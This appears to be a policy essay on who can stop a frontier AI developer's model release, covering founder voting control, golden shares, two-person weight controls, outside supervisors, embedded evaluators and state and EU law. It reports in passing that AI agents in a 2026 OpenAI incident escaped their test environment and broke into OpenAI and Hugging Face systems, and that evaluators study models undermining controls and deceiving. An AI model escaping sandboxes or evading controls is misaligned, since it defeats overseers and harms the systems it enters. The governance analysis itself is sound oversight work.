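FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indexes, has a voting test. Its *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) explains that the company introduced the test after consulting investors in 2017, and kept it this year because investors disagreed about relaxing it. Under its *Russell US Equity Indexes IPO Fast Entry and Minimum Eligibility Requirements* (2026), a new company gets up to 12 months to pass if early holders have agreed not to sell their shares yet.

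The test is too weak to affect most founders. A founder with ten-vote shares would have to own about two thirds of the company before everyone else's votes fell below 5% of the total. It mainly excludes companies that sell non-voting shares to the public.

Faster index entry also weakens investors' bargaining position. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's stock in its first month. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that the company will join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21. A fund that tracks that index must buy the stock even if its manager dislikes the founders' guaranteed majority.

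An index provider could instead refuse dual-class companies without a sunset clause. S&P Dow Jones Indices went further in 2017 and stopped adding any company with several share classes to the S&P 500, but it dropped the ban in 2023. The ban did not noticeably discourage founders from using dual-class shares. By MSCI's count, 71% of the large American companies that listed in 2021 had share classes with unequal votes.

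### Pressure before a listing

Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) is a brief for investors, published three weeks before SpaceX listed. It argues that social media companies did harm while their founders were shielded from investor pressure, and that AI matters too much to leave to unaccountable "founder kings". It urges investors to act before AI developers list, while the terms are still negotiable and the companies need to raise money.

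The advice on timing is sound, because a founder with a majority can block almost any later change. But investors may gain little even by objecting early, as the SpaceX case shows. Levine and colleagues sent their objections a week before the company published its prospectus, and Fortune found that the prospectus contained every provision they had criticized. SpaceX still raised more than $85 billion. Reuters reports that some investors saw giving up votes as necessary to get access to a company like SpaceX.

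Anthropic listed five months after SpaceX, and its founders still got their guaranteed majority of general votes. OpenAI has not listed yet, so investors can still bargain over its terms. If they demanded equal votes, they would weaken the Foundation, which, unlike them, has a duty to the public.

Open MIC treats accountability to investors and to the public as parts of one cause. The two overlap when a founder's recklessness also costs the company money, but investors may demand a dangerous release if it is profitable.

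### The case for founder control

Suppose a model would earn a company $5 billion, but the company's safety team wants to hold the model back for a year. If every share has one vote, a hedge fund could buy a small stake, nominate new directors and promise shareholders the $5 billion. A chief executive who foresees that campaign might release the model before any investor demands it.

A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore the hedge fund. A founder who owns 13% of the company would give up $650 million by waiting, which a multibillionaire can afford, and would still have a job. A sunset clause on the founder's extra votes could leave no one at the company able to refuse the money. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), an article about Fried and Reiter's paper, raised this worry about investors before Anthropic disclosed its founders' voting share.

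*AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital firm Variant, is skeptical of restraint that requires no sacrifice. It points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development while it was the most valuable developer, so a coordinated pause would also have kept its rivals from catching up. A founder who gave up a large profit for safety while competitors went ahead would be better evidence for the case for founder control. No release decision by Meta, SpaceX, Google or DeepSeek clearly meets that standard.

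I find the defence a persuasive reason to protect release decisions from investors, but a much weaker reason to give founders that protection.

A founder with voting control can withhold a model over investors' objections, but can also release a dangerous one. Replacing founder control with equal votes per share would therefore make the company more accountable to its owners without ensuring safer releases. A trust or foundation can also resist investors, and it need not depend on one person's judgment.

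### What could reach a single release

A company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, but time limits, stake floors and wedge caps may take years to remove a founder's majority. Even then, shareholders usually have to wait for an annual meeting to replace directors. Exchange and index rules apply mostly when a company lists. All these measures can make a founder more answerable for a long record of decisions, including a pattern of careless releases.

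Only the changes to the board could work quickly enough to affect the release of a particular model. An independent chair could make sure that directors see the test results before the release, and a board majority that the founder cannot remove could tell managers to wait. Both reforms depend on managers telling the board about a planned release in time. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder would also have to vote to give up power.

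## Reforms that let someone other than the founder stop a release

People whom a founder only has to consult about a release have what Variant calls a "say" rather than a "stop". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent the action in time to change the outcome, and they must answer for failing to do so.

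The table compares seven designs.

| Design | Who holds the stop | What triggers it | What the holder can see | Who can remove the holder | Has anyone used it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board safety committee with a veto | Directors | Any planned release | What managers report | The founder, unless others elect the members | OpenAI has one, with no confirmed use |
| Golden share (one share with a veto over listed actions) | Trustees | Events listed in the charter | What the charter entitles them to | Whoever the trust's rules name | No known case at a frontier developer |
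| Charter purpose tied to a named test | A court, if shareholders sue | Release without passing the test | Evidence from the lawsuit | Nobody, but the founder may be able to change the charter | No known case |
| Two-person approval | A second keyholder | Any copying of the weights for publication | What the keyholder demands before approving | The founder, if the keyholder is an employee | No known refusal at a frontier developer |
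| Protected staff objection | Any employee, if an objection pauses the release | The employee's judgment | The employee's own work | The founder, though the dismissal may be illegal | Used in factories, with no known case at a frontier developer |
| Outside supervisor | A person independent of the company | A published list of actions | Nearly everything an employee sees | An independent body | No, it is only a proposal |
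| Outside evaluators working at the company | Nobody | Nothing | Agreed internal records and staff | The company, when the agreement ends | There is no stop to use |

To test these reforms, suppose a founder has 60% of the votes at a Delaware company and is its chairman and chief executive. On Monday the safety team reports that a new model can build working cyberattack tools and recommends keeping the weights private. The founder wants to publish the weights on Friday.

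### A board committee with a veto

A board can require a safety committee's written approval before anyone publishes a model's weights, rather than just giving the committee a chance to object. OpenAI's safety committee can halt releases, and Mark Zuckerberg has proposed that Meta's independent directors review them.

If the committee refuses on Wednesday, the founder can use the 60% to remove its members, on the same day if the charter allows written consent, and the replacements can approve the release by Friday. A board loyal to the founder could also abolish the committee.

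The committee would keep its veto if the charter created it and let only outside shareholders or a trust elect and remove its members. The founder would first have to agree to that amendment. Managers could still avoid the committee by calling a release a minor update, so the rule should cover every publication of weights for a model above a certain size, whether or not managers consider the model dangerous.

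### A golden share held by a trust

A purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, could hold a golden share with a veto over publishing any model that crosses a defined danger threshold. Variant recommends attaching the veto to its own class of stock, because Delaware law requires a class's consent before a charter amendment can take away its rights. The founder, with 60% of the votes, therefore could not override the trust in an ordinary vote.

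Some companies outside AI give a trust or foundation a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. A purpose trust holds all the voting stock of the clothing company Patagonia but only 2% of its equity. A foundation holds about 77% of the votes and 28% of the stock of the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Variant cites research in which foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as comparable investor-owned ones and survived longer. But these trusts and foundations control whole companies, so their record is only indirect evidence about a veto over one product.

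Opponents of a veto can try to remove the people who hold it. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission. In late 2025 Magnum, which took over Unilever's ice cream business, decided that the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them. The dispute is still in court.

A company can also get around its charter. In 2024 a Delaware court let The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, move to Nevada on a simple majority vote. The company's charter required a two-thirds vote for some changes but did not mention moves out of state. The founder in the example might escape the golden share by moving or merging the company, unless the veto also covered those steps.

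Neither maneuver is likely to work by Friday, so the trust's main problem that week is finding out about the release beforehand. If the trustees learn of it from the news, people will already have copies that nobody can take back, and the trustees can only sue afterward. The charter should require the company to give them notice and test results at least ten days before publication, so they have time to ask a judge to block it.

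### A charter purpose that a court can check

Many public benefit corporations have purposes so broad that no fact could show a breach. The software company Veeva promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". Variant suggests that an AI developer write into its charter a promise to deploy frontier models only after a named safety evaluation, or to keep a defined class of capability out of its products. A judge could check either promise against the facts.

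With the board's help, the founder could amend this purpose unless the charter required more than a simple majority. If an amendment needs a fraction *T* of all votes, a founder with 60% needs this fraction of the other shareholders' votes:

(*T* − 0.6) / 0.4

| Votes needed to change the purpose | Share of other shareholders' votes the founder needs |
| --- | --- |
| Simple majority | None |
| Two thirds | 16.7% |
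| 75% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |

Under a two-thirds rule, the founder would need only one in six of the other votes. The threshold would have to exceed 80% before the founder needed most of them. Even modest protection is rare. Variant cites a 2024 study of all nineteen public benefit corporations then trading on US markets, which found that only four required a heightened vote to weaken the mission.

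The choice of test is also a weak point. If the charter names a biology test, a model that builds cyberattack tools can still pass. A test that was difficult in 2026 may be useless by 2028, and developers can train models to do well on it. The charter could instead name an outside body to choose the tests, but the safeguard would then depend on that body's judgment and independence.

To stop the release in the example, shareholders would need to learn about the failed test and reach a judge before Friday. The safety team's warning is internal, so they probably wouldn't find out in time.

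### Two people to publish the weights

A two-person rule can make an unauthorized release physically difficult as well as illegitimate. The company encrypts the model's weights, and two people must enter separate credentials before anyone can copy the weights out. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the two keys for launching a nuclear weapon, which are too far apart for one officer to turn both. The rule would also help protect the weights from theft.

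If the founder holds one key to a release and the head of safety holds the other, the founder can dismiss a head of safety who refuses and give the key to someone more willing the next day. The second key should therefore belong to someone the founder cannot dismiss, such as a trustee, and any change of keyholder should take at least a month.

Engineers also need access to the weights to run the model on the company's servers, so a determined chief executive might order them to make a copy. The second keyholder would therefore need the power to inspect the security system, or at least to send in people who can.

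### Protection for staff who object

On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for people who challenge decisions about AI. Their design would give a supervisor the objector's name but keep it from the public.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects staff responsible for managing safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to their managers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections don't give anyone the power to stop a release.

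In the example, an engineer could refuse to upload the weights, but the founder could ask another engineer to do it. A protected objection would be more powerful if it automatically delayed publication, perhaps for two weeks, while a committee answered it in writing. An employee with a grudge could abuse this, but a two-week delay is minor compared with an irreversible mistake, and the committee could end the delay early if the objection was frivolous.

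### Named owners, outside supervisors and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. They ask every developer three questions: who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An adequate answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way of stopping the system that somebody has used or tested. A developer that has never tested its way of stopping the system should admit it.

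The first proposed measure is a record of each consequential decision, which the developer starts before acting. It covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what happened afterwards. If someone overrode a warning, the public summary includes that person's name. Anyone who later reviews the decision judges whether it was reasonable at the time, because people who are punished for every bad outcome will choose whatever is easiest to defend.

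In the example, the record would show that the founder overrode the safety team. This might deter a founder who feared lawsuits, but many founders already announce open releases proudly and under their own names.

The second measure is the outside supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare evaluators working inside AI companies with bank supervisors and find three things missing. The evaluators have no funding independent of the company, no agreed series of steps from a question up to an order, and no power to act at the end of it. Their supervisor would have an employee's access and be paid from a pool that several developers fund. The chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor, who could halt a short list of actions:

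- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

This supervisor could read Monday's warning and order a halt before Friday, which makes it one of the strongest designs in the table. But its power would initially come from a contract, and the founder could withdraw from it or move the work to another company. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract "binds least when it matters most" and want law to replace it eventually. Until then, they suggest that the stops take effect only once enough developers have signed, so that the first to sign does not fall behind.

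A supervisor with the power to stop a release may also fail to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over the bank, but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The third measure is to publish two durations for each model. The first is how long the developer took to build it, from the start of training until it was ready for release. The second is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope was fixed in advance. A body independent of the developer would define what counts as a completed review.

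Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. After two years, the company has built six models and the team has reviewed three. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for important questions about one model that remain unanswered when the next model goes ahead. They don't treat development time or review time as a measure of safety, since a review's length doesn't show how good it is. They therefore also want developers to publish in advance which checks must be complete before the next step.

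An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how long checking can take. AI agents escaped the limits of their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If OpenAI had published the weights of those models in June, the audit would have come too late to stop the release.

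A developer can publish the decision record, the clocks and a map of who can override whom without waiting for its rivals. At a founder-controlled company, that map would show that the founder could override nearly everyone. Publishing it would not restrain the founder, but customers and investors could ask for a better arrangement before signing a contract.

The proposal rests on theory and on analogies with fifty older institutions, from football referees to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that these do not prove the measures would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if developers adopted the proposal.

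### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. No developer is known to have given outside evaluators the power to stop a release.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began in October. METR will publish its findings, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants its evaluators to hold no Anthropic stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

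OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- **Transluce** is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
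- **METR** is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.
- **Goodfire** is analyzing the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

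The terms protect some independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but cannot suppress a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can also tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the four groups are good choices but that their access falls short of what Altman pledged.

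OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. An evaluator in the example might hear about the safety team's warning on Monday and question the founder on Tuesday, but the public report could appear months after Friday. Such reports can still have political effects. NPR reports that one on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research led to calls for regulation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

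Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both control their companies, signed a White House accord on September 29 with four other technology executives and President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The board committee could interpret its task as permission to delay a release, but the accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirement.

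### What the law requires before a release

| Law or program | Disclosure | Power to block a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and serious incidents | None, though the state can seek fines afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, with risk assessments and incident reports for the most capable models | Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model, but companies need no routine approval |
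| US federal review | Early versions of models, from companies that take part | None, since companies can decline |

SB 53 allows a founder to publish the required report at the same time as the model's weights. The report must summarize the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, but nobody has to approve it. Fines are limited to $1 million per violation, which is little money for a frontier developer.

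SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. This could matter more than the fine, because the business judgment rule does not protect a founder's decision to knowingly make the company break the law. A founder who knowingly releases a model when the framework prohibits it would lose that protection. The founder can avoid this by weakening the framework first, but the company must then publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

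New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. Amodei describes both state laws, along with SB 315 in Illinois, as transparency legislation, and argues that governments should now require technical testing as they do for aircraft. Anthropic (2026) proposed such a requirement in June, along with outside evaluators and disclosure. Anthropic sells closed models, so these rules would probably hurt it less than a company that gives its weights away.

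The EU AI Act is the strongest of these laws for this purpose. It excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin notes that this exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale. The Act presumes such risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, which covers most frontier models. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be months before release.

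The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to know enough to act before the release. The founder could also try to keep the model off the European market, and people elsewhere could still upload copies of it.

US federal agencies review some frontier models before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies agreed to give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the White House has kept its framework for such reviews secret. Officials who saw a founder's model early could warn against releasing it, but outsiders cannot check what result would prompt a warning.

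Developers can also skip voluntary review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

### Would a veto only move the power?

A veto takes power from one founder and gives it to a few trustees, directors or supervisors whom the public did not elect either. Their power is smaller than the founder's, because someone who can only block a release cannot launch a product, choose a chief executive or spend the company's money. Veto holders who are too cautious delay a useful model, but a founder's mistaken release of open weights cannot be undone.

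Whoever holds the power to stop a release still needs limits. Variant notes that there may be no shareholder with enough votes to remove a controlling trust that goes wrong. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate company, tried to sell the business, and Pennsylvania's attorney general had to sue to block the sale. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms, a right to a fast appeal, and an emergency stop that expires unless an independent body extends it. Publishing the reasons for each stop, with dangerous details removed, would also let outsiders see whether companies were being treated fairly.

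The worry that these rules would favor closed developers is harder to answer. A rule that applies only to open weights would favor companies that sell access to their models. Even a rule that covers both kinds of model, and depends only on how dangerous they prove in testing, would stop more open releases than hosted ones, because a hosted model can pass with filters that anyone could remove from an open one. Oversight also has fixed costs, which the largest companies can most easily afford.

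Part of this difference is justified because open weights are harder to control. A low threshold would go beyond what is justified and keep out useful competitors for little gain in safety. One remedy is to judge each release by how much danger it adds beyond that of the models people can already download, and to lift a stop once an equally capable open model appears. In the example, the case for stopping Friday's release would be weak if three equally capable open models were already available.

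If publication is vetoed, the founder still has the model. The company could sell access to it, or use it privately to build a stronger one while no one else had it, so a veto that covered only open weights could make the founder more powerful. The list that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose avoids some of this problem because it also covers large training runs and the company's own use of agents.
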